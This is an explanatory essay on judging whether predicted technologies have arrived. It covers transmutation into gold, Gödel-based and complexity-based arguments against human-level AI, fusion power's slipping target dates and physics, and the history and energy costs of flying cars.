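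Nuclear reactions can change the nucleus because they involve far more energy than chemical reactions. Physicists at Harvard made radioactive gold from mercury in 1941, and according to Gibney (2025), physicists at CERN's SPS accelerator detected lead changing into gold between 2002 and 2004. *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, published by CERN in May 2025, describes a cleaner measurement at the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's largest accelerator. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at nearly the speed of light, they produce an intense electromagnetic field that can knock protons out of a nucleus. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. CERN estimated that collisions in its four main experiments between 2015 and 2018 made about 86 billion gold nuclei, with a total mass of 29 picograms. Making a single gram at that rate would take more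 than 100 billion years. The nuclei are also short-lived. According to Jowett's *Alchemy by pure light* (2025), they travel hundreds of metres before they hit the inside of the beam pipe.

Transmutation has arrived if a demonstration is enough, but not yet if arrival requires gold that somebody can sell at a profit. The Wigner Research Centre for Physics in Hungary considers it far too costly for industry. A forecaster in 1850 would have needed to ask whether the prohibition covered every means of changing lead into gold or only those then in use.

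### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Mathematicians have proved many limits on what computers can do, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys them. These results alone do not show that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, since many of the limits also apply to people. There are, however, two arguments for its impossibility, or for a similar conclusion.

The older one uses the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system F that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) that F cannot prove. The sentence amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence", so if F is consistent, it is true. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961, in a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*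 (2025), that minds therefore differ from machines:

1. A machine is a "concrete instantiation of a formal system", so everything it can prove is provable in some system F.
2. Suppose that such a machine has exactly the abilities of a human mathematician.
3. The machine cannot prove G(F).
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine cannot, and the same holds for any other machine.

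Most critics attack the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can usually prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish that for a system as complicated as a human mind. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Gödel himself was more careful than Lucas. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he claimed only that either the mind surpasses every machine or some true statements of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable.

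The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a mathematician is F and trusts her own methods, so she believes that everything F proves is true. Add the statement "I am F" to F and call the result F′. She can reason that F′ proves only truths, and that G(F′) is therefore true and unprovable in F′. But her reasoning uses only what F′ contains, so F′ can prove G(F′). Penrose concluded from this contradiction that she cannot be F. The philosopher David Chalmers blamed the assumption that she knows her own methods are sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reports a related objection by the logician Peter Koellner, who thinks the logical problems in Penrose's argument probably cannot be resolved.

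Alan Turing had already suggested a simpler reply, that an intelligent machine need not be consistent. Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) argues that part of their work is choosing which assumptions to start from, that this part is fallible and follows no precise calculus, and that nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from doing it. Dropping the consistency requirement seems to me the most damaging reply for forecasting purposes, because no common definition of AGI requires a machine that never contradicts itself.

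### Is learning from human behaviour intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove something narrower, that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-like intelligence by learning from human data. Their argument begins with an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

1. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it.
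2. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program below a fixed length that responds as a person might, more often than chance by a margin that is not negligible.
3. Computer scientists already believe another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to be intractable. It supplies examples labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short program labels them all correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which.
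4. If Ingenia had a method for her task, she could run it on those examples. A program that beat chance would show that the first case held, and failure would point to the second.
5. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so no such efficient method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the fourth step. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, so a method that works on human behaviour need not work on them. The proof shows only that no efficient method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy adds that if the proof were valid, the same steps would prove that computers cannot learn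 to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that they learned to classify in 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy also considers how to repair the proof. One way would be to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for a system designed to suit the task. Another would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including some that nobody can learn from examples. But people have little working memory, and the algorithms they do carry out may all be known already. He does not claim to have shown that the task is feasible. Even a repaired proof would cover only learning from human data, much as the chemist's objection to the alchemist covered only chemistry.

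### What the brain proves

The human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, shows that a physical object can do the full range of human intellectual work. Any argument that physical law forbids such an object must therefore contain a mistake. Perpetual motion has no such natural example.

The brain does not show that a digital computer could match its abilities. Penrose holds that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Few neuroscientists agree, but a working brain is compatible with his view. If he were right, someone might still build a device that used those processes. The brain also does not show that people can find a workable design. Nor does it show that learning from records of human behaviour is enough, since evolution shaped the brain before any individual began to learn.

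Newcomb objected that birds did not prove a flying machine possible, because the machine had to do more than a bird does. The same objection applies to machine intelligence only under some definitions. A machine that matches human intellectual work would only do what brains already do. The 2023 survey of AI researchers used a more demanding definition, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The objection applies there, since no brain has done that.

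## Fusion power

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. No law of physics forbids a power station that runs on it. The Sun runs on fusion, but it is weak evidence that a power station could, because its core gives off less heat per cubic metre than a human body does. The Sun shines brightly only because it is so large. A power station needs a much more intense reaction in a much smaller space.

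### What a fusion power station must achieve

Most projects use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron, which carries four fifths of the energy out of the fuel, and a helium nucleus, which can keep the other fifth inside as heat. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they collide at great speed, so the fuel must be hotter than about 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons.

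A plasma loses heat constantly. Physicists judge a machine by the plasma's density n, its temperature T and its confinement time τ, which measures how long it holds its heat. Doubling the density quadruples the fusion heat in each cubic metre, because there are twice as many nuclei and each has twice as many partners. Between roughly 100 and 200 million °C, doubling the temperature also quadruples it, approximately. Fusion heating therefore grows as n²T², while the plasma loses heat at a rate proportional to nT/τ. Fusion heating keeps up with the losses when

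n × T × τ ≥ a constant

The left side is the triple product, and the condition is a form of the Lawson criterion. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains it in detail. For deuterium and tritium the constant is about 3 × 10²¹, with n in nuclei per cubic metre, T in thousands of electronvolts (one thousand is about 12 million °C) and τ in seconds. A plasma at 160 million °C with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, must hold its heat for about two seconds. Laser machines compress the fuel so hard that it needs to hold together for less than a billionth of a second.

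A plasma that reaches the constant heats itself. Below it, a plasma needs outside heating but can still produce more fusion energy than the heating supplies. The ratio of fusion power to heating power is the gain, Q. Because a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma, a gain of Q requires reaching Q/(Q + 5) of the constant. A gain of 1 requires one sixth of it, and a gain of 10 requires two thirds.

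The whole plant must also produce more electricity than it uses. Suppose the heaters deliver 40% of their electricity to the plasma, and turbines turn 40% of the heat that comes out into electricity. Each unit of electricity used by the heaters then yields 0.4 × 0.4 × (Q + 1) units, so the plant breaks even at a gain, Q, of about 5. Magnets, pumps and refrigerators also use electricity, which raises the required gain further.

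Finally, the station has to sell its electricity at a competitive price. It must run for most of the year, withstand years of neutron bombardment and make its own tritium, which barely exists in nature. The triple product measures none of this, and Wurzel and Hsu call it only one of many equally important factors in judging whether a design could become a commercial product.

### Seventy years of promised dates

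In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva with a prediction about fusion. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that he expected useful electric power from it by 1975 and insisted that this was conservative. His own prediction was only that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. He pointed out that no known science showed this to be impossible. The IAEA, the UN's atomic energy agency, considers him right in a sense, because by 1975 physicists had confined plasma at about 12 million °C and detected neutrons from it. The prediction that Time reported has still not come true.

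According to Modern Power Systems, reporters at the next conference, in 1958, asked Bhabha how long the work would now take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." Experts whom the RAND Corporation questioned in 1964 expected controlled fusion power in the mid-1980s.

After the 1973 oil crisis, American officials aimed to have a working fusion reactor by 2000. The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) described five rates of progress, called Logics. It estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars, and could start operating between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding and results. The reference case, Logic III, had it starting in 1998. The plan said that at the lowest rate of spending, the country might never have a practical fusion system.

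ITER, an experimental reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France, has its own series of target dates, and private companies have set more since 2021.

| Forecaster | Made in | Promised event | Date | Years ahead | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, as reported | 1955 | Useful electricity | 1975 | 20 | Still waiting |
| Bhabha | 1958 | Useful electricity | 1976 | 18 | Still waiting |
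| US planners, Logic III | 1976 | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 | Still waiting; Congress did not fund it |
| US officials | 1990 | Demonstration reactor | 2020 | 30 | Still waiting; Congress did not fund it |
| ITER | 2006 | First experiments | 2016 | 10 | Missed |
| ITER | 2010 | First experiments | 2019 | 9 | Missed |
| ITER | 2016 | First experiments | 2025 | 9 | Missed |
| ITER | 2024 | First experiments | 2034 | 10 | Not yet due |
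| Helion | 2021 | Net electricity from a prototype | 2024 | 3 | Missed |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 2021 | Net fusion energy from a prototype | 2025 | 4 | Missed |
| Helion | 2023 | Power plant online | 2028 | 5 | Not yet due |

The planners made the American dates of 1976 and 1990 conditional on funding, which Congress did not provide. Scoring them simply as wrong ignores that condition.

### Is fusion always thirty years away?

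If fusion were always forecast to be 30 years away, as the saying goes, the predicted date would slip by one year every year. We can compare this with the actual slip rate, which is the change in the predicted date between two forecasts divided by the number of years between them.

| Promise | Years between forecasts | Movement of the date | Slip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity or demonstration reactor, 1955 to 1976 | 21 | 23 years | 1.1 |
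| US demonstration reactor, 1976 to 1990 | 14 | 22 years | 1.6 |
| ITER's first experiments, 2006 to 2024 | 18 | 18 years | 1.0 |
| ITER's use of deuterium and tritium, 2016 to 2024 | 8 | 4 years | 0.5 |
| Commonwealth's prototype, 2021 to 2026 | 5 | at least 2 years | at least 0.4 |

The saying that fusion is always 30 years away is about right on how fast the promised date slipped until 1990, but the promised wait was often shorter. Bhabha promised fusion in 20 years, the 1976 planners in 22, and the officials of 1990 in 30. Some scientists still talk in decades. Kimberly Budil, head of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, said in December 2022 that a few decades of research could put scientists in a position to build a power plant, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. Companies now promise one in about ten years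 or less, but they are also raising money on those promises.

In both 2006 and 2024, ITER's first experiments were expected in about ten years. The delay is a little smaller than this suggests, because the first experiments now planned are more substantial. Earlier plans had ITER starting with a brief test of an incomplete machine. It is now due to start with a 27-month research phase, according to *World's largest engineering project begins to recreate the Sun's energy on Earth* (2025). The planned start of operation with deuterium and tritium, which matters more for energy, moved from 2035 to 2039.

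In 2024, ITER was scheduled to start using deuterium and tritium in 15 years. If that date keeps slipping by half a year per year, ITER will start using them in 2054. In general, a date that is G years away and slips by s years per year arrives after G/(1 − s) years, or never if s is 1 or more. This is only arithmetic on two schedules, and managers can change course, but it shows why the slip rate is a better guide than the length of the delay to whether a project is late or will never finish.

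### What the machines have achieved

Between the late 1960s and 1996, physicists raised the triple product in tokamaks, which confine plasma with magnets in a ring-shaped chamber, by a factor of about 100,000. It doubled in less than two years on average, while the promised date for a reactor slipped by more than a year each year. In 1996 the Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹, half the self-heating value, though it used deuterium alone and produced little fusion energy. In 1997 the European machine JET used deuterium and tritium and produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.67. Progress then slowed because the next large step needed a much bigger machine and ITER was late. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) plots the triple product and the gain against the date of each result.

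Lasers produced the first gain above 1. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Budil's laboratory fires 192 beams into a small metal cylinder, whose walls give off X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium. Its managers had aimed to reach a gain above 1, which they call ignition, by 2012. NIF first did so on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5. On 7 April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.1. By October 2025 it had achieved ignition ten times, according to OKdiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser*.

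Better capsules explain part of the rise. In the older design, the tungsten-containing carbon layer had sharp edges, where the shell tended to break up and mix with the fuel. In the new design, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, describes two shots with this design that yielded up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest earlier shot.

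NIF is still far from producing electricity. Its lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid per shot. Turbines could turn 8.6 megajoules of heat into perhaps 3.4 megajoules of electricity, roughly 1% of what the lasers used. Modern lasers are more efficient, but a power station would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second. NIF exists mainly to help maintain American nuclear weapons, and some of its shots serve only that purpose. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes one such shot, in which researchers cut windows in the cylinder to let X-rays out, so that they could later test how materials respond to the radiation.

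### ITER, Commonwealth and Helion

ITER's managers aim to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, and do not plan to generate electricity. The project's recent problems have been in manufacturing. Tests in 2021 revealed a leak in a cooling pipe, which engineers traced to cracks caused by mechanical stress and leftover chlorine. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) reports that they decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe. The delay is costing about €5 billion. Workers also spent three years correcting the edges of the steel sectors that form the reactor chamber.

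Assembly has gone better since. On 28 July 2026 workers lowered the sixth of nine modules into place, nearly half a year early. According to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, they now expect to install the last one in mid-2027, about six months ahead of schedule. The dates for research operations (2034), full magnetic energy (2036) and deuterium-tritium operation (2039) have not changed.

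Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC near Boston. Its stronger magnets hold a denser plasma, which allows the smaller size. In January 2026 the company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said SPARC was about 70% complete. He said that fusion was "two years away", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), but he was talking about switching on SPARC, which will supply no electricity.

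By late July the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, put completion at about 80%, and in Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* he declined to update the date. At the recent pace of ten points in roughly seven months, the company would finish SPARC in the autumn of 2027, leaving little time for delays if it is to meet its target of starting it that year. Its first power plant, ARC, is due on the grid in the 2030s. In June the company announced that it had published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

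Helion, a company near Seattle, has the earliest target date. It plans to use deuterium and helium-3, whose reaction mostly releases charged particles. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field, and Helion wants to turn that push directly into electricity without a steam turbine. This could lower the gain it needs but leaves little room for energy losses, because the machine has to recover nearly all of the large amount of energy it puts into each pulse. David Kirtley, the chief executive, says that existing power electronics lose 5% to 10% of the electricity passing through them, and that halving this loss could double a fusion system's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*.

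In 2021 Helion said its Polaris prototype could show net electricity as soon as 2024. Polaris has since reached 150 million °C and measurable fusion, but Helion has reduced the aim from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Neuhauser (2026) explains in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company could meet the new aim by converting any amount of fusion energy into electricity.

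Helion promised Microsoft in 2023 that Orion, its first power plant, would be online by 2028 and reach 50 megawatts after a year of ramping up, which implied full power in 2029. An executive now says full power will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, so the earliest date has slipped by at most a year. The 2028 goal has changed more. Helion no longer promises on its website that Orion will produce electricity that year, only that it will begin "initial operations", which it does not define. The company still says it aims to supply Microsoft by then.

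Two physicists questioned Helion's approach in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas argued that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner examined Helion's plan to keep the electrons much cooler than the nuclei, which the design needs because hot electrons radiate energy away as X-rays. He found that maintaining this temperature difference probably would not work in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover the energy before the nuclei cool, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Outsiders have little to check this against. A June article, reproduced in Shanahan (2026), *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*, noted that Helion had published no peer-reviewed papers showing how its reactor works.

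If Nicolas and Lackner are right, Helion's reactor may never work as a power plant, but that would not rule out Commonwealth's, which uses a different fuel and confinement method. Alain Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects all of them to be late. He says that connecting a fusion plant to the grid will "never happen" in the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*.

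### Why the dates moved

One explanation is that the physics turned out to be harder than expected. In the 1950s physicists hoped that magnetic fields would hold plasma with almost no leaks, but turbulence carried heat out far faster than simple theory predicted. Early claims of success, such as the one made for Britain's ZETA machine in 1958, turned out to be wrong when checked. The GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in the late 1970s that fusion was still in basic research and that it was premature to assume scientists had identified all the problems, although planners in 1976 had already set a date for solving them.

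Fusion is late because the physics is hard, but the record gives little reason to think it will never arrive. The triple product kept rising, and NIF has now shown that a controlled reaction can release more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. The remaining risk is in engineering that nobody has tested at full scale, above all walls that survive the neutrons and a system that makes enough tritium. If that engineering fails, deuterium-tritium plants could remain permanently out of use, although no known physical law requires it to fail.

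Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money. Congress agreed in 1980, declaring in law that funding limited progress more than technical barriers did and that speeding up the work would require doubling the budget within seven years. The budget did not double. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion in 1990 dollars, less than a third of the $36 billion that a 1976 estimate implied for the whole programme. Officials then called for about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s, but Congress cut the budget by about a third in 1996.

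Money is only part of the answer, because seven large partners have paid for ITER and it is still 18 years late. Private investment now provides a better test. Fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and if lack of money was the main obstacle, their dates should slip less than the government's did. Commonwealth's schedule has slipped by at least 0.4 years per year, which is a lower rate than the government's so far, but five years is a short record. Low funding delays fusion but prevents it only if nobody ever decides to pay for it. The 1976 planners projected that fusion would never arrive at their lowest level of funding.

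Competition from cheaper energy sources explains much of the shortfall in funding. When oil was expensive, the United States wanted a reactor by 2000. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) later wrote that energy and economic circumstances had changed and that it had to change some of its priorities. Its advisers noted that the programme plan did not explicitly extend to a prototype demonstration (ERAB, 1986). Gas, wind and solar power have since become much cheaper. Most fusion designs would boil water to drive a turbine, as coal stations do, so even if the reactor cost nothing, the owner would still have to pay for the rest of the station.

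Of the three explanations, competition from cheap power sources is the strongest reason to give "never" some probability, but only if arrival means wide use. Engineers could build a working plant in the 2030s or 2040s, but few utilities might want another. Demand from AI data centres may help, because their owners will pay more for steady power. Google has agreed to buy half of ARC's output, and Helion must pay Microsoft penalties if it misses its deadline. Even so, Microsoft said in The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* that it would bring all of its own power to its data centres near Orion if fusion did not work out.

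## Flying cars

Americans could buy a government-certified flying car in the late 1950s, but almost nobody did. The term originally meant one vehicle that its owner could both drive on the road and fly. Journalists now also use it for electric aircraft that cannot drive. Anyone scoring a forecast of flying cars therefore has to decide which machine the forecaster meant and how many people must own or use one for the forecast to count as correct.

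### Ford, Taylor and Moller

Writers often quote Henry Ford as saying in 1940, "Mark my word: a combination airplane and motorcar is coming." He did not say when it would come or how many people would own one, so nobody can prove the prediction wrong. His company had flown a one-seat aeroplane, the Flivver, in 1926, but he abandoned the project after his test pilot died flying one in 1928.

The US government wanted flying to become as common as driving. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, its head of civil aviation, called for an aeroplane that would cost about $700, roughly the price of a car, and his office ordered several experimental machines. One had a folding rotor, and in 1936 its pilot landed it in a small park in Washington and drove it through the streets to the Department of Commerce.

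Moulton Taylor, an engineer in Washington State, came closer to a product. He first flew his Aerocar in 1949. It was a two-seat car that towed its own wings and tail as a trailer, and one person could attach them in about five minutes. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, the forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified it in December 1956. Taylor built six in all. An aircraft manufacturer agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if he could find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many.

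Paul Moller, a former engineering professor in California, designed the Skycar to take off vertically from a driveway and carry four people at over 300 miles an hour. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued him for selling unregistered stock and making unsupported claims about the machine. According to its complaint, about 40 years of work had produced a prototype that could hover about 15 feet above the ground. Moller settled the case and paid $50,000. The Skycar never got far enough for the FAA to approve or reject it for sale.

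### Electric air taxis and their dates

Light batteries and cheap flight computers have since made it possible to replace one large rotor with many small electric ones. The industry calls these aircraft eVTOLs, for electric vertical take-off and landing. Most will be used as taxis or for sightseeing.

EHang, a Chinese company, is the furthest ahead with regulators. Its EH216-S carries two passengers and no pilot, and Chinese authorities have approved its design, production, airworthiness and operators. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reports that the series has made nearly 100,000 flights and that EHang has run trials in Guangzhou and Hefei for about a year and a half. In August the company still lacked final permission to sell tickets to the public in Hefei. Hu Huazhi, the chief executive, said that a serious accident in June involving a piloted light aircraft had made regulators more cautious,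 although it had no direct connection with EHang's aircraft. EHang withdrew its revenue target for the year. It delivered 36 aircraft in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 in the first but down from 52 a year earlier. In late November *EHang Aktie*, a German article for investors, still described paid passenger service in China as slower to arrive than the company had hoped.

The Californian companies Joby and Archer each need a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. Joby has finished three of the five stages. By 30 October 2026, it had done 83% of its work on the fourth stage and the FAA had done 78% of its own, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*. Joby carried more than 44,000 passengers that quarter, but through Blade, a business it bought that flies conventional aircraft, mainly helicopters.

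In July Joby was still "on track" to start commercial flights by the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* reports that by November Joby and Archer had both moved their first American passenger flights to 2027. Archer had permission for piloted demonstrations from ordinary runways but had not yet switched from vertical to wing-borne flight with a pilot aboard. The Gulf launches have slipped too. Joby had told investors to expect its first passengers in Dubai in 2026, but in mid-October regulators in the United Arab Emirates were still working with both companies on certification, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE flying taxis* (2026).

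Two other companies want to sell to private owners. Aridge, an affiliate of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, makes a six-wheeled vehicle that carries a folding two-seat aircraft in the back. Only the aircraft can fly, and it cannot drive. Adorno (2026), in *This Chinese Company Just Took A Big Step Towards Flying Cars*, describes watching the aircraft fly for about five minutes in November. It can fly for at most 20 minutes, and Chinese rules keep it below 394 feet.

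In March 2025 XPeng aimed to begin mass production of its flying car in 2026, according to Lim's (2025) *Xpeng aiming to begin mass production*. About 20 months later, the target is 2027, with sales from the second half of the year at about $300,000, according to Metbuat.az's *Xpeng” uçan avtomobilini 300 min dollara satacaq*. In early December Aridge, XPeng's flying-car unit, was still waiting for its Chinese type certificate, and it hopes to start service in Indonesia in 2028 at the earliest, according to VietTimes' *Ô tô bay Trung Quốc hướng tới thương mại hóa*. Aridge reports more than 7,000 orders, which Mediafax's *Mașina zburătoare XPENG, prezentată la Salonul Auto de la Paris* distinguishes from deliveries.

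Alef, in California, is the only one of the five trying to build a single vehicle that drives and flies. *California Firm Starts Building First Customer-Bound Flying Cars* (Daleo, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Alef started building a first version for a few early customers to test under controlled conditions. Alef designed it to meet the American rules for ultralights. Under these rules the pilot needs no licence, but a powered machine can carry only one person, must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, and can be flown only for recreation and not over towns.

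Alef's own figures warrant caution. Alef (2026) claimed 3,500 pre-orders worth $1 billion, roughly the number of orders times the $300,000 price. In May the company also claimed more than 1,000 flights, but according to SlashGear's *Alef Hits Back At Tesla's 'Flying Car'*, in October it had only just logged its thousandth.

Alef now plans to begin selling its flying car in 2027, according to Thompson (2026) in *Company who made $300K flying car that soared over multiple Teslas*. In 2025 the company described a vehicle that would lift off from the road and pass over traffic. Alef's chief executive, Jim Dukhovny, now warns buyers not to count on taking off in a city centre and expects the first users to be people in mountains and other places with poor roads, according to Dagens PS's *Slår Tesla*.

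These machines and the Aerocar give a different answer under each criterion:

| Arrival criterion | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One vehicle drives and flies | Met in the 1930s |
| A government certifies such a vehicle | Met by 1956 |
| Private buyers can take delivery of one | Met by the Aerocar, then abandoned; Alef promises sales in 2027 |
| A government certifies an electric air taxi | Met in China in 2023; still waiting in the United States |
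| Anyone can buy a ticket for regular flights in one | Still waiting in China and the United States |
| Most households own a flying car | Still waiting |

Ford's forecast came true within sixteen years if a certified machine is enough, but it remains unfulfilled after 86 years if he meant something as common as his own cars. The same ambiguity applies to the individual flying platforms on a well-known 1967 list of forecasts.

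Aridge's factory can make 5,000 aircraft a year, and the company could expand it to 10,000. At the higher rate, the factory would need about 130 years to supply one American household in a hundred. Factories grow when products sell, as Ford's did, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that a working machine and a full order book are weak evidence that most people will ever own one.

### What hovering costs

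EHang's aircraft provides one set of numbers for comparing flying with driving. Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội* gives its maximum take-off weight as 620 kilograms, its width as 5.73 metres, its longest flight as about 25 minutes and its range as about 30 kilometres. A hovering machine stays up by pushing air downwards, which takes at least this much power:

P = √(T³ / (2ρA))

T is the upward force in newtons, ρ the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre) and A the area that the rotors sweep. The force must equal the weight, 620 × 9.81, or about 6,080 newtons. If the rotors filled a circle as wide as the whole machine, A would be 25.8 square metres, and

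P = √(6,080³ / (2 × 1.2 × 25.8)) ≈ 60,000 watts

Real rotors cover less area and waste some power, so the true figure may be twice as high. Even at 60 kilowatts, one minute of hovering uses a kilowatt-hour. An electric car that uses 17 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres would travel about six kilometres on that.

| Way of covering 30 kilometres | Energy |
|---|---|
| Electric car | 5 kWh |
| Rotors alone, at 60 kW for 25 minutes | 25 kWh |
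| Winged aircraft of the same weight, with two minutes of hovering | about 8 kWh |

The middle figure is rough because it ignores losses, but it also ignores that rotors need less power in forward flight than in a hover. The last row assumes wings that produce ten times as much lift as air resistance and propellers that waste a fifth of their power. With wings, flying takes less than twice as much energy as driving, which is why Joby and Archer use them.

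Energy is also a small part of the price. EHang planned to charge 299 yuan a passenger at first, or 598 yuan for a full aircraft. At one yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 25-minute flight would cost about 25 yuan.

Weight is a bigger problem. A battery stores roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so a 25-kilowatt-hour battery weighs about 125 kilograms, a fifth of the machine's total weight. Doubling the flight time would use up most of the weight allowance for passengers. The Aerocar did not have this problem because petrol stores about 60 times as much energy per kilogram.

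### Why most garages have none

By the same calculation, air leaves the rotors at about 10 metres a second and can reach nearly 20 below them, which is gale force. An aircraft landing in a driveway would blow over the neighbours' dustbins. Rotors are also noisy. Small electric ones can be much quieter than a helicopter's, but people who accept one helicopter an hour may not accept an aircraft flying from every house on the street.

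Pilot training is another obstacle. A private pilot licence in the United States requires at least 40 hours of flight time, and most students take longer. EHang and Aridge hope automation will make most of this training unnecessary, and EHang's aircraft already flies without a pilot.

Light aircraft are also more dangerous than cars. In the United States, they are about seven times as dangerous per mile, with roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, or one every 12 million miles at 120 miles an hour. Cars have about one fatal crash every 90 million miles. A driver whose engine fails can pull over, but a pilot may have to make an emergency landing. A flying car could also be damaged on the road, and even a minor bump in a car park could make it unsafe to fly.

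Interstate highways took away much of the reason to fly. Congress approved the money for them in June 1956, six months before Taylor received the certificate for his Aerocar. The Aerocar flew at about 100 miles an hour and needed an airfield. A 200-mile trip in it would take about three hours: two in the air, 20 minutes of driving at each end, and 20 minutes to fit and check the wings. A car on an interstate at 65 miles an hour takes about the same time, and the driver doesn't have to wait for good weather.

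### J. Storrs Hall's argument

J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, rejects the explanation that people didn't want flying cars. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (first published in 2018), he argues that energy use per American grew by about 2% a year for generations and then stopped growing in the 1970s. He also graded the predictions of science-fiction writers and futurists, and found that those needing little energy had mostly come true. He judged that the internet had achieved 150% of what Arthur C. Clarke predicted for a global library, and that artificial intelligence had reached 80% of Clarke's prediction. Moon bases, undersea cities and travel at 1,000 miles an hour for a cent a mile had failed, he thinks because society lost its appetite for energy.

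Hall also blames regulation and lawsuits. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Injured people could sue over a decades-old design, and manufacturers had to add the cost of insurance to the price of each new aeroplane. Nobody was going to develop a flying car while private aeroplanes were becoming unaffordable.

The strongest objection to this argument is that Taylor failed to find 500 buyers in the early 1960s, when he already had his certificate, energy use was still rising fast and the lawsuits had hardly begun. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, which partly tested the claim about lawsuits. Deliveries recovered to a little over 3,000 a year by 2007, which suggests that the lawsuits had done real harm, but this was still less than a fifth of the 1978 figure.

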